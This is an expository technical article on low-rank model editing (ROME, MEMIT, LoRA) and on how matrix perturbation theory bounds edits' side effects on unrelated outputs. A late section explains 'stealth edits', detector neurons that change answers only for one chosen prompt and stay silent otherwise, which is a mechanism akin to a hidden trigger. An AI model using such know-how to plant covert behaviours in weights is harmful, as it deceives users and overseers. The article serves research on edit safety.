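# Bounding the side effects of low-rank weight edits with matrix perturbation theory

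## What a low-rank weight edit is and what counts as a side effect

A low-rank weight edit changes a trained language model by adding a small, highly structured matrix to one or more of its weight matrices, the tables of numbers that hold what the model learned in training. The usual aim is to correct a fact, for example when a company has appointed a new chief executive and the model still gives the old name. Retraining a large model to correct one name would cost far too much, so researchers have developed methods to compute the needed weight change directly. This field is called model editing or knowledge editing.

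Every weight matrix holds more than one fact and helps process every word of every prompt, so any addition to it can change answers that the edit was not meant to affect. Matrix perturbation theory, the part of linear algebra that studies how a matrix's behaviour changes when a small matrix is added to it, can bound some of these changes. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, applied it to editing after checking that the matrices their editors added were far smaller than the original weight matrices. How useful these bounds are depends on what the edit adds and which changes count as side effects.

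### The edited layer as a key-value store

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a long list of numbers for each token, its hidden state, through a stack of layers. Every layer adds two things to the hidden state. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward block then works on each token separately. The block multiplies its input by one matrix, passes every entry of the result through a simple nonlinear function σ, and multiplies by a second matrix. Leaving out a normalisation step, and writing F for the first matrix and W for the second:

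k = σ(Fh), v = Wk

Nearly all the edits discussed here modify W, which different papers label W_proj, W_out or W_down.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) interpret W as a linear associative memory, an idea from the 1970s, in which k is a key and v is the value that W returns for it. When the model reaches the last token of "Space Needle", the feed-forward block forms a key for that subject, and the value it returns helps the model say "Seattle" later. Their evidence came from an experiment that added noise to hide the subject of a prompt, then restored single pieces of the original computation to see which ones brought back the right answer. Over 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, restoring feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token raised the probability of the right answer by up to 6.6 percentage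 points on average, compared with 1.6 points for attention outputs at the same token. This supports the memory interpretation but doesn't prove it. The algebra of editing doesn't depend on that interpretation, because it holds for any matrix W.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state by one more matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. An edit to W in a middle layer affects the logits only through the later layers.

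### Size and shape of a matrix

The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each vᵢ is a unit-length input direction, each uᵢ is a unit-length output direction, and each number σᵢ ≥ 0 is a singular value. (The subscripted σᵢ and vᵢ are unrelated to the nonlinear function and the value vector above.) The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. W maps vᵢ to σᵢuᵢ. By convention, σ₁ is the largest singular value.

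The rank of a matrix is the number of its non-zero singular values. A rank-one matrix has only one, so it maps every input perpendicular to one direction to zero and sends all other inputs along one output direction. The spectral norm ‖W‖₂ is the largest singular value σ₁, which is the largest factor by which W can stretch any input, so ‖Wx‖ ≤ ‖W‖₂‖x‖ for every x. The Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, or equivalently of the squared singular values. The two norms are equal for a rank-one matrix. The condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest non-zero one. When it is large, W stretches some directions far more than others, and recovering a key from its value becomes sensitive to small numerical errors.

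The running example is the two-by-two matrix W = diag(3, 1), which triples the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged. Its singular values are 3 and 1, its rank is 2, its spectral norm is 3, its Frobenius norm is √10 ≈ 3.16, and its condition number is 3.

### ROME: a rank-one matrix for one fact

Meng and colleagues' editor, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), needs a target key k∗ and a target value v∗. To get the key, they run the model on the subject's name after each of about 50 short random prefixes and average the keys at the name's last token. To get the value, they use gradient descent to find an output vector that makes the model give the new answer when substituted for the block's real output. A penalty in that search keeps the model's predictions for "[subject] is a" close to the original ones, which gives some protection against side effects before any weights change. The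 edit ΔW must then satisfy ΔWk∗ = r, where r = v∗ − Wk∗ is the desired change in output.

Infinitely many matrices do. ROME picks the one that least disturbs the associations already in W. Put the existing keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K and their values as the columns of V, and assume that W is already the best least-squares fit between them, which means WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. The problem is to minimise ½‖(W + ΔW)K − V‖_F² while holding (W + ΔW)k∗ = v∗. With a vector Λ of Lagrange multipliers for the constraint, setting the derivative to zero gives

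(W + ΔW)KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk∗ᵀ

Subtracting the equation for W leaves ΔW KKᵀ = Λk∗ᵀ. Now let C be the key covariance, the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text. It differs from KKᵀ only by a constant factor, which Λ can absorb, and it is symmetric. If C is also invertible, then ΔW = Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ. Applying both sides to k∗ gives r = Λ(k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗), which fixes Λ, and so

ΔW = r (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

This is a column times a row, so it has rank one. Multiplying C by a positive constant doesn't change it, because the constant cancels. C can therefore be defined as a sum, as Meng and colleagues do, or as an average, as others do.

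Nobody can inspect the keys that training stored, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text. The formula does not require W to be a perfect least-squares memory, because it also gives the ΔW that minimizes the average of ‖ΔWk‖² over ordinary keys, subject to ΔWk∗ = r.

In the running example, let C = diag(1, 0.25), so that on ordinary text the first input coordinate has mean square 1 and the second has mean square 0.25. The unedited layer maps k∗ = (1, 1) to Wk∗ = (3, 1), and the edit should change this output to (3, 2), so r = (0, 1). Since C⁻¹ = diag(1, 4), we have C⁻¹k∗ = (1, 4) and k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗ = 5. Multiplying the column r by the row (1, 4)/5 gives a ΔW with rows (0, 0) and (0.2, 0.8). Then ΔWk∗ = (0, 0.2 + 0.8) = (0, 1) = r, as required. Four-fifths of this change comes through the second coordinate, which has the smaller mean square on ordinary text.

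### MEMIT and LoRA

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the idea to many facts at once with an editor called MEMIT, which they tested on batches of up to 10,000. Let K₁ hold the new keys and R the desired changes, one column per fact. MEMIT minimises the squared error over old and new associations together, with no hard constraint, and the same subtraction as before yields

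ΔW = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, with C₀ = λC

λ sets the weight of old associations against new ones, and a typical value is 15,000. In tests, raising it preserved more of the original behaviour but weakened the edits. The formula for a single edit shows why. If s stands for k∗ᵀC₀⁻¹k∗, then ΔWk∗ = r·s/(1 + s), which always falls short of r. With s = 5, the edit achieves five-sixths of the requested change, whereas ROME achieves all of it.

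The rank of MEMIT's ΔW is at most the number of facts in the batch. With several thousand facts, ΔW can stop being low-rank in any useful sense, because the smaller dimension of W is only a few thousand in models the size of GPT-J (6 billion parameters). MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J it edits six, starting with the lowest, which gets a sixth of the change. The next gets a fifth of what remains, and so on. MEMIT recomputes the keys after each step because editing one layer changes the inputs to every layer above it.

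*ManiEdit* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still uses the formula in an editor for long passages of text. Its first update is exactly MEMIT's, and later updates add a projection that prevents them from acting on the keys of earlier edits.

*LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which learns a low-rank ΔW by training. It freezes the original W and writes ΔW as a product BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. The rank of ΔW is at most the small dimension they share. In the usual procedure, as *BaLoRA* (2026) describes it, B starts at zero and A at small random values, so training starts from the unedited model. Merging BA into W afterwards gives a model that takes no more compute to run than the original. A bound on side effects can treat the merged BA like any other ΔW.

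How BA was produced still matters. No key covariance enters the calculation, so BA's effect on unrelated keys depends on the training data and the loss. *KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) points out a weakness of cross-entropy, the standard loss. It falls when the target's logit rises, but it also falls when other tokens' logits drop, and it keeps rewarding the target after the answer is already likely enough.

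### One edit, many at once, or one after another

Edits can be applied singly, jointly or in sequence. In single editing, each edit is applied to a fresh copy of the original model. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun et al., 2025) used single editing in its main comparison and found only minor side effects. Mass editing solves for many facts jointly and applies one update. Sequential editing adds updates one after another, so after N edits the matrix is W + ΔW₁ + … + ΔW_N, where each ΔWⱼ is computed from the model produced by the previous j − 1 edits. Even if every ΔWⱼ has rank one, the sum of the updates can have rank N.

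Experiments mix these procedures, and papers label them loosely. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, applied MEMIT in successive batches of 100 but LoRA one edit at a time. Jeong and colleagues put their results under the heading "3k sequential editing", but their own method trains on all 3,000 edits together in shuffled mini-batches. Comparing figures across papers therefore requires checking which procedure each one used.

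### The standard scores

Almost every paper reports the same three scores. Efficacy (also called reliability) is the share of edits for which the model gives the new answer to the prompt used in editing. Generalisation is the same share on rephrased prompts. Locality is the share of prompts outside the edit's scope for which the answer stays the same. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) defines locality this way, comparing the edited model with the model before editing.

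An example from Meng and colleagues' ROME paper illustrates efficacy, generalisation and locality. They edited GPT-2 XL to say that Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine. Efficacy measures whether the model says so when prompted in those words, and generalisation measures whether it also does when the prompt reads "My favorite scientist is Pierre Curie, who". Locality measures whether the model's output about other people, such as the physicist Robert Millikan, stays the same. After the ROME edit, the model still gave Millikan's field as astronomy, the same incorrect answer as before, while two competing editing methods made it describe him as a medical scientist.

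Measures with the same name can differ in strictness. On CounterFact, the dataset of 21,919 false statements that Meng and colleagues built for such tests, efficacy requires only that the new answer be more probable than the old one, not that the model would produce it. Many evaluations also feed the model the correct answer's earlier tokens while it is answering, a practice called teacher forcing, and cut its output to the correct length. When Yang and colleagues let models answer without these aids, average success on a question-answering set fell to 38.5%, compared with the roughly 96% that earlier evaluations had suggested. Papers also use the names differently, since "specificity" normally means locality but *MuEdit* (2026) uses it for efficacy.

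CounterFact's version of locality, the neighbourhood score, departs furthest from the definition above. It takes other subjects that share the edited subject's old answer and counts how often the model gives that answer a higher probability than the newly inserted one. The score doesn't compare the model's behaviour before and after the edit, so even unedited GPT-J scores only 83%.

### Which behaviour counts as unrelated

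A side effect is any change in behaviour outside the edit's intended scope, which someone has to define. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) therefore tests locality separately on other facts about the edited entity and on general abilities such as mathematics. In practice, "unrelated behaviour" has meant neighbouring facts, scores on general benchmarks, or the whole distribution of the model's output, so an edit can look harmless by one measure and bad by another.

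Even among facts, the measured side effect depends on the test prompts, because the damage is concentrated near the edit and random questions mostly miss it. Meng and colleagues tested plain fine-tuning on GPT-2 XL with two datasets. On zsRE, which draws its unrelated questions at random, accuracy on those questions fell only from 24.2% to 23.2%. On CounterFact, which tests neighbouring subjects, the score fell from 78.1% to 40.4%.

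The neighbourhood score also misses some side effects because it compares only two tokens. In an invented example, the logits after "The Eiffel Tower is in" are 8 for Paris, 3 for Rome and 2 for Vatican, and an edit moving the Louvre to Rome shifts them to 8, 4 and 9. The test records a success because Paris still beats Rome, but the model now answers "Vatican". *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) reports real logits shifting this way. It also reports that mentioning the Louvre made an edited model complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome". To catch such cases, the paper's test puts the edited statement before each neighbourhood prompt, which lowered ROME's score on GPT-J from 0.79 to 0.33. Some of that drop comes from the confusing prompt, because the unedited model's score also fell, from 0.83 to 0.63, but the gap between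 the edited and unedited models grew from 0.04 to 0.30.

Their other remedy was to compare whole output distributions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence sums P(w) log(P(w)/P∗(w)) over every token w, where P is the unedited model's distribution and P∗ is the edited model's. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and defines locality itself as the deviation between the model's output before and after the edit, without reference to a correct answer. After 2,000 MEMIT edits in one batch to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the neighbourhood score fell only from 89.3% to 87.7%, but the model's top prediction for the next token stayed the same on just 76.8% of the queries, with a KL of 0.43. Accuracy against the dataset's own answers rose from 21.3% to 23.4%, which also counts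 as a side effect if locality is defined by change. The test covers only the first token of the answer, so it gives little evidence about how a longer reply would drift.

This definition suits perturbation theory, which also compares W + ΔW with W, without reference to a right answer. Benchmarks are coarser, because their scores change only when answers change, but they catch some damage that locality tests can miss. Anand made 1,000 sequential edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with AlphaEdit, a relative of MEMIT that restricts updates to input directions that other knowledge hardly uses. Edit success was perfect and locality looked unremarkable, but the score on MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, fell from 0.6275 to 0.2750, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing.

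Jeong and colleagues report the reverse. After 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with another editor, UltraEdit, the average over five benchmarks was 60.80 against 62.11 before, while locality stood at 6.38 out of 100. Part of the conflict probably lies in the locality tests. Jeong and colleagues score against the unedited model's own predictions, and by that stricter standard AlphaEdit on Qwen does not look clean at all: its locality after 3,000 edits was 0.07. (That is three times as many edits as in Anand's run, so the two results are not directly comparable.)

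A model's benchmark score can also stay the same while its output distribution changes. In Anand's experiments, a cautiously tuned LoRA left MMLU unchanged at 0.6275 after 1,000 edits, but perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, nearly tripled from 9.80 to 28.96. The model also got worse at choosing whether to rely on a retrieved document or its own memory for facts that no edit had touched. Anand measured this by ranking the model's decisions from most to least confident and tracking the error rate down the list. The resulting measure of error rose by 0.107, compared with 0.005 when random low-rank noise of the same norm was added to the same layers.

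## Bounding the change in the edited layer's output

An edit adds ΔW to a layer's weight matrix W, so the layer's output for a prompt with key k changes from Wk to (W + ΔW)k. The difference is exactly ΔWk, which takes one multiplication to compute. The key stays the same because the edit doesn't change the layers below. An edit spread over several layers, like MEMIT's, can also change the key. If changes in lower layers shift it by δ, the output changes by ΔWk + (W + ΔW)δ.

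Nobody can run this calculation on every prompt users will type, so the editor needs a summary of ΔWk over many keys. The two obvious summaries are its largest possible size and its average size, and which of two edits looks safer can depend on which summary the editor uses.

### The worst case

By the definition of the spectral norm, ‖ΔWk‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖₂‖k‖. This holds for every key, including unsampled ones, and computing ‖ΔW‖₂ requires no text. However, the bound is often loose. In the running example, ROME's edit has rows (0, 0) and (0.2, 0.8), so its spectral norm is √(0.04 + 0.64) ≈ 0.825. For the unit-length key (1, 0), the bound is also 0.825, but the actual change is (0, 0.2), whose length is about a quarter of that. The change equals the bound only for keys parallel to (0.2, 0.8).

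Any edit that satisfies ΔWk∗ = r has a spectral norm of at least ‖r‖/‖k∗‖, because it multiplies the length of k∗ by that factor. The edit rk∗ᵀ/‖k∗‖² attains this minimum. In the example, its rows are (0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). Its norm is 0.707, which is smaller than ROME's, so it would be the better choice if only the worst case mattered.

Bounds of this kind still guide the design of weight edits. In *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026) choose which weights to rescale by maximising a difference between two such bounds, one for prompts that request bad behaviour and one for prompts that request good behaviour. Their edit is sparse rather than low-rank. They use the bounds only to motivate this selection rule, and test the model's behaviour separately.

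### The average case

The average takes into account which keys the model actually uses. For any key, ‖ΔWk‖² = tr(ΔW kkᵀ ΔWᵀ), where tr (the trace) is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Averaging both sides over ordinary text turns kkᵀ into the key covariance C:

average of ‖ΔWk‖² = tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ)

If e₁, e₂, … are orthonormal eigenvectors of C, and cⱼ is the mean square of ordinary keys along eⱼ, then the mean squared change in the layer's output over ordinary keys is c₁‖ΔWe₁‖² + c₂‖ΔWe₂‖² + …. The same edit therefore changes the output more along directions where ordinary keys tend to be large.

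In the running example, C = diag(1, 0.25). The average squared change is 0.2² × 1 + 0.8² × 0.25 = 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2 for ROME's edit and 0.5² × 1 + 0.5² × 0.25 = 0.3125 for the smallest-norm edit, about 56% larger.

| | ROME's edit | Smallest-norm edit |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm | 0.825 | 0.707 |
| Change at key (1, 0) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Change at key (0, 1) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Average squared change | 0.2 | 0.3125 |

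So an edit with a smaller ΔW norm doesn't necessarily have less effect on ordinary text. ROME uses a ΔW with a larger norm so that most of it acts along directions in which ordinary keys have small components.

### Why no other edit has a smaller average

As mentioned earlier, ROME's edit minimises this average among all edits that send k∗ to k∗'s requested change r. Liu and colleagues prove it in the *ManiEdit* paper with a Lagrange multiplier. A different argument also shows how much any rival edit loses. Write ℓ = k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗ and call ROME's edit E = r(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ/ℓ. Any other matrix that sends k∗ to r has the form E + D, where Dk∗ = 0. Its average squared change is

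tr((E + D)C(E + D)ᵀ) = tr(ECEᵀ) + 2 tr(DCEᵀ) + tr(DCDᵀ)

The middle term vanishes. Since CEᵀ = CC⁻¹k∗rᵀ/ℓ = k∗rᵀ/ℓ, the product DCEᵀ equals Dk∗rᵀ/ℓ, and Dk∗ is zero. The last term is the average of ‖Dk‖², which is never negative and, if C is invertible, is zero only for D = 0. E is therefore the unique minimiser. The minimum itself follows from ECEᵀ = rrᵀ/ℓ, whose trace is

‖r‖² / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

In the example, this is 1/5 = 0.2, as before. The smallest-norm edit differs from ROME's by a matrix D with rows (0, 0) and (0.3, −0.3). The average of ‖Dk‖² is 0.09 + 0.0225 = 0.1125, which equals 0.3125 − 0.2.

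The proof takes k∗ and r as given. Finding a target value closer to the layer's current output would help more than any refinement of the formula, because halving ‖r‖ cuts the minimum to a quarter.

Statisticians call the denominator ℓ a leverage score. It is large when k∗ lies in directions that ordinary text seldom uses, so *ManiEdit* anchors its edits at high-leverage tokens, where a given change disturbs ordinary outputs least. The average of kᵀC⁻¹k over ordinary text is tr(C⁻¹C), the number of entries in a key, which is 14,336 for Llama-3-8B. If k∗ has average leverage in that model, the root-mean-square change on ordinary keys is ‖r‖/√14,336, less than 1% of the change at k∗.

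For editors that only approximate the requested change, higher leverage can mean larger side effects. For a single fact, MEMIT delivers the fraction ℓ/(λ + ℓ) of r, so its average squared change is ‖r‖²ℓ/(λ + ℓ)². This rises with leverage until ℓ = λ and falls after that. At low leverage the edit does little harm because it makes little of the requested change. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*, saw a similar pattern across 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B and GPT-J. They scored each edit by a version of leverage divided by the strength of the penalty on old knowledge. Edits with low scores tended to fail and barely moved the logits on unrelated facts, while edits with high scores tended to succeed and moved them considerably.

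### What the average hides

For a single ROME edit the change at any key has a simple form:

ΔWk = α(k) r, with α(k) = k∗ᵀC⁻¹k / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

The edit moves every output along the line of r, and only the amount differs between inputs. At k∗, α is 1. Over ordinary text, the average of α² is 1/ℓ, but this average does not determine how the values are spread.

*On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) uses α to measure how much of an edit made in English reaches the same fact in another language. In Llama-3.1-8B, α peaked at about 0.4 for German, near layer 12, and stayed below 0.08 in every layer for Hindi and Urdu. Verma and colleagues wanted the edit to spread, but α also measures unwanted spread when k belongs to some other fact.

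The average change can be small even when the outputs for rare keys change a lot. Suppose, in the running example, that 99% of ordinary keys are about (1, 0) and the remaining 1% are (0, 5). The covariance is still diag(1, 0.25) and ROME's average squared change is still 0.2. But the edit changes the layer's output for the rare key from (0, 5) to (0, 9), which is four times the requested change. If every key were instead (±1, ±0.5), with the signs equally likely and independent, the covariance and the average would be the same, but no output would change by more than 0.6.

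The average limits how common such cases can be. By Markov's inequality, the share of ordinary keys with |α| ≥ t is at most 1/(ℓt²). At a leverage of 14,336, at most 0.7% of keys can receive a tenth or more of the requested change. That is one token in 143, so a page of text could contain several. If α were normally distributed, a tenth of the requested change would lie twelve standard deviations out and would practically never occur. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) models keys as normally distributed when it explains how covariance-based editors protect old knowledge. It also treats the edited concept and the old one as statistically independent, and concludes that k∗ᵀC⁻¹k is close to zero. But that model only implies that α is zero on average, not that it is zero for each key. *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) also reports that the measured interference between facts is centred on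 zero with heavy tails. Most pairs of facts barely interact, but strong interactions are much more common than a normal distribution would allow.

Keys missing from the sample are a worse problem, because the optimisation steers the edit towards them. ROME divides the component of k∗ along each direction eⱼ by cⱼ, which gives more weight to directions the sample rarely uses. Many directions look nearly unused. Liu, Liu and colleagues collected keys from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences and found that the top 1% of singular values made up over 23% of the sum of all singular values, with a long tail near zero. Other kinds of text may use those directions. Suppose the edited model in the running example is used on text that uses both coordinates equally, so that the true covariance is diag(1, 1). ROME's average squared change is then 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68 and the smallest-norm edit's is 0.5, which reverses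 their ranking. Verma and colleagues compared the directions that English keys use least with the corresponding directions for more distant languages, and found the two sets more than 75 degrees apart. A covariance estimated from English text may therefore be poor at predicting how an edit affects the layer's output on Hindi text.

Keys close to k∗ receive nearly the full change, because α is continuous and equals 1 at k∗. This lets an edit carry over to paraphrases, but the edit can also affect other facts about the same subject. Since attention draws only on earlier tokens, the model forms the same key for "Pierre Curie" whether the words that follow concern his field or his birthplace. ROME edits the layer's response to that key, so the full change applies to both questions, and no choice of ΔW at that layer could change the response for one without the other. Any protection for the birthplace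 must come from the choice of v∗ and from the later layers.

The average can mislead even as a rough guide. Liu, Liu and colleagues tracked the total squared change on the sampled keys through 10,000 sequential edits. At some stages their editor, GEDIT, produced a larger total than another editor, HSE, but still preserved unrelated answers better. They attribute this to GEDIT's complete protection of the most heavily used directions. If they are right, which directions a change affects matters as well as its total size.

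### Which facts suffer from a rank-one edit

Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, studied the problem in models whose entire knowledge they controlled. They invented 200 entities and 50 relations and linked them into two knowledge graphs: one in which every pair of entities was equally likely to be linked, and one in which a few entities had many links and most had few, as in the real world. They turned each link into a three-token sentence (subject, relation, object), with five interchangeable names for every entity and relation. They trained GPT-2-style models with 6, 12 and 24 layers on these sentences until the models answered about 99% of all questions correctly. They then used ROME to link a subject to a new object and checked the models' answers about the other facts.

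Between 99.0% and almost 100% of facts that shared only the relation with the edited fact kept their original answer. Facts that shared its subject kept theirs much less often, from 17% in the 24-layer model of the uneven graph to 57% in the 6-layer model of the evenly linked one. This is the pattern to expect if facts about one subject share a key.

The change at the edited layer explains only part of the difference in survival between subject-sharing and relation-sharing facts. Takahashi and colleagues computed σ₁v₁ᵀk, the signed amount by which the rank-one update moves the output for key k. Its average was larger for subject-sharing facts in all six models, but the gap varied widely. In the 6-layer model of the evenly linked graph, the averages were 19.2 for subject-sharing facts and 3.8 for relation-sharing ones. In the 24-layer model of the same graph, they were much closer, at 7.3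 and 5.7, yet 36% of the subject-sharing facts survived compared with 99% of the relation-sharing ones.

They also examined which edits do the most harm. In the uneven graph, the model lost more accuracy when the edited subject had more links, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.94. In the evenly linked graph, the correlations were only 0.26 to 0.33. Some of this effect is probably arithmetic, since a subject with more facts has more facts to lose. They also measured how far the subject's hidden state moved at the edited layer, which for a single-layer edit is exactly ‖ΔWk‖ at the subject's key. This distance was a useful warning sign in some models and uninformative in others. It correlated with the damage at 0.64 and 0.71 in the two shallower models of the uneven graph, at about 0.3 in all three models of the other graph, and at −0.05 in the deepest model of the uneven graph.

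In all six models, the facts about the edited subject that changed had relations more similar to the edited relation than the facts that didn't change. They also tended to have answers in crowded regions of the model's output space, although these differences were small and one model showed the opposite. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) similarly treats densely packed neighbouring facts as more exposed to collateral change. In Takahashi and colleagues' models, damaged facts also had higher "distortion", which is the movement of the final representation divided by the movement at the subject. That result is nearly circular, because a fact's answer is more likely to change when its final representation moves further.

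These results all come from using ROME on small models with one-token names. In natural text, the words before a name change its key, so facts about the same subject may not share a key as exactly as they do here.

### A bound on how often a selective edit fires

ROME leaves the output for a key k unchanged only if α(k) is exactly zero, so the edit changes the output at least slightly for nearly every input. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) raise this objection to both ROME and MEMIT in *Stealth edits to large language models*, and doubt that anyone can guarantee that an edit acting linearly on all inputs is harmless. They instead propose an edit that is inactive for almost all inputs. It replaces one row of the feed-forward block's first matrix, F, with a detector for a particular prompt, and the matching column of W with a vector that produces the corrected answer. The nonlinearity σ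 between the two matrices maps strongly negative numbers to roughly zero, so the new column contributes only when the detector responds.

The detector relies on the normalisation step before the block, which puts all inputs on a sphere. After rescaling, every prompt p has a feature vector φ(p) of length 1. If τ is the feature vector of the prompt to be corrected, the detector fires when φ(p)·τ ≥ 1 − θ. Sutton and colleagues set θ to 0.005, so φ(p) must lie within about 5.7 degrees of τ.

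How often unrelated prompts come that close depends on how widely their features are spread. The measure of spread is an intrinsic dimension. For two independent draws x and y from a distribution D, it is

n(D, δ) = −1 − log₂ P((x − y)·y ≥ δ)

The constants make n(D, 0) equal to d when D is uniform over a solid ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. For vectors of length 1, (x − y)·y equals x·y − 1, so when δ is slightly below zero, n(D, δ) depends on how often two random prompts have almost parallel features. The rarer this is, the higher the dimension. The dimension can be far lower than the number of coordinates in the feature vector.

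The theorem concerns a fixed edited prompt and test prompts drawn at random from some distribution, whose features then follow D. It states that

P(the detector fires) ≤ 2^(−(1 + n)/2), with n = n(D, 2θ(θ − 2))

Suppose two independent test prompts both trigger the detector. Their features x and y lie in the same small cap of the sphere around τ, and the two most distant points of that cap have an inner product of 2(1 − θ)² − 1. Hence (x − y)·y is at least 2(1 − θ)² − 2 = 2θ(θ − 2). The probability that two random prompts are this close is 2^(−(1 + n)) by definition, so the probability that both trigger the detector cannot exceed this. Since that probability is the square of the probability that one prompt does, a single prompt triggers the detector with probability at most 2^(−(1 + n)/2).

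Because of the square root, guaranteeing at most one false firing in a thousand requires an intrinsic dimension of about 19, at which only one pair of random prompts in a million is that close. For layer 18 of GPT-J, Sutton and colleagues report a dimension of 16.7 in a variant that places the edits in an extra block, which gives a bound of 0.22%. The threshold θ matters just as much. With θ = 0.05 instead of 0.005, the bound was roughly 10% or worse in most layers of most models.

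Several conditions limit what the theorem covers:

- It applies to edits with a thresholded detector acting on unit-length features, and so not to ROME, MEMIT or a merged LoRA.
- The test prompts must be independent draws from the distribution whose dimension enters the formula. A reworded version of the edited prompt is not a typical draw from Wikipedia, and a bound computed on Wikipedia says little about it.
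- Llama-type models have no bias terms in which to store the threshold. Sutton and colleagues substitute a direction along which the features are almost constant, and assume that the remaining variation is negligible.
- The inequality is proved, but n is estimated from a finite sample (20,000 Wikipedia prompts in their main tests), so the resulting percentage is an estimate as well.
- The bound is for one detector. For many edits the individual bounds add up, and 10,000 detectors at 0.22% each give a total far above 1, which rules out nothing.

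Measured rates were much lower than the guarantees. Sutton and colleagues built detectors for 1,000 CounterFact-style edits and ran them on text from the Pile, a large mixed collection. None fired on 9,710 prompts in Llama-3-8B or on 8,640 in GPT-J. They also compared single edits with ROME's by dividing the edited model's perplexity on other prompts by the original model's. In Llama-3-8B, this ratio was 1.0007 for their edits and 1.036 for ROME's. The comparison favours their method because it aimed to correct only one prompt, and they did not test whether the correction carried over to paraphrases.

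A detector that never fires can still change the layer's output, because installing it overwrites an existing neuron. Sutton and colleagues choose the neuron whose incoming weights are smallest in total. In the later layers, deleting that neuron accounted for most of the small rise in perplexity.

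## Predicting how an edit changes singular values and singular vectors

The output change ΔWk depends only on the edit and the key, not on W itself. But according to many accounts of editing damage, a model breaks down when edits distort the largest singular values of its weight matrices or rotate the corresponding singular vectors. Perturbation theory bounds the change in the singular values for every edit, but it bounds the rotation of the singular vectors only when the singular values are far enough apart, which they rarely are in large language models.

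### How far singular values can move

Weyl's inequality, which *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) gives for matrices of any shape, limits the movement of every singular value by the spectral norm of the edit:

|σᵢ(W + ΔW) − σᵢ(W)| ≤ ‖ΔW‖₂

For the largest singular value this is just the triangle inequality, because the length of (W + ΔW)x is at most ‖Wx‖ + ‖ΔWx‖.

In the running example, the edited matrix has rows (3, 0) and (0.2, 1.8). The edit changes the singular values from 3 and 1 to about 3.01 and 1.79. Weyl's bound on each change is 0.825. The smaller value changes by 0.79, close to the limit, and the larger one by only 0.01.

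The change in the i-th singular value is approximately uᵢᵀΔWvᵢ, the part of the edit that sends the i-th input direction to its own output direction. Here it gives 0 and 0.8, very close to the true changes. The estimate is only first-order, and it becomes unreliable when singular values nearly coincide.

### Why directions need a gap

An edit can rotate a singular vector a lot while barely changing its singular value. For example, if W were the identity matrix, every direction would be a singular direction with value 1, and a tiny edit could make any of them the leading singular direction. The spectral gap, which is the distance between a vector's singular value and the neighbouring ones, limits how far a small edit can rotate the vector.

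The argument is shortest for a symmetric matrix A with eigenvalues λⱼ and eigenvectors uⱼ. Let û be a unit eigenvector of the perturbed matrix A + E, with eigenvalue λ̂. Multiplying (A + E)û = λ̂û by uⱼᵀ and rearranging gives

(λ̂ − λⱼ) uⱼᵀû = uⱼᵀEû

So the component of û along another eigenvector uⱼ equals uⱼᵀEû divided by the distance between the two eigenvalues. Squaring these components and adding them up over all the other eigenvectors yields

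sin θ ≤ ‖Eû‖ / gap ≤ ‖E‖₂ / gap

where θ is the angle between û and its original counterpart, and the gap is the smallest distance from λ̂ to any of the other original eigenvalues. This is the single-vector case of the Davis–Kahan theorem of 1970. It applies directly to the key covariance C, which is symmetric. Where neighbouring eigenvalues of C nearly coincide, as they do in its long tail near zero, a small sampling error can turn the individual eigenvectors a long way.

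Weight matrices are not symmetric and usually not even square. Wedin extended the result to singular vectors in 1972. In the form that *Community Detection from Aggregated Relational Data* (2026) uses, the bound for the leading direction is

sin θ ≤ max(‖ΔWv̂₁‖, ‖ΔWᵀû₁‖) / gap

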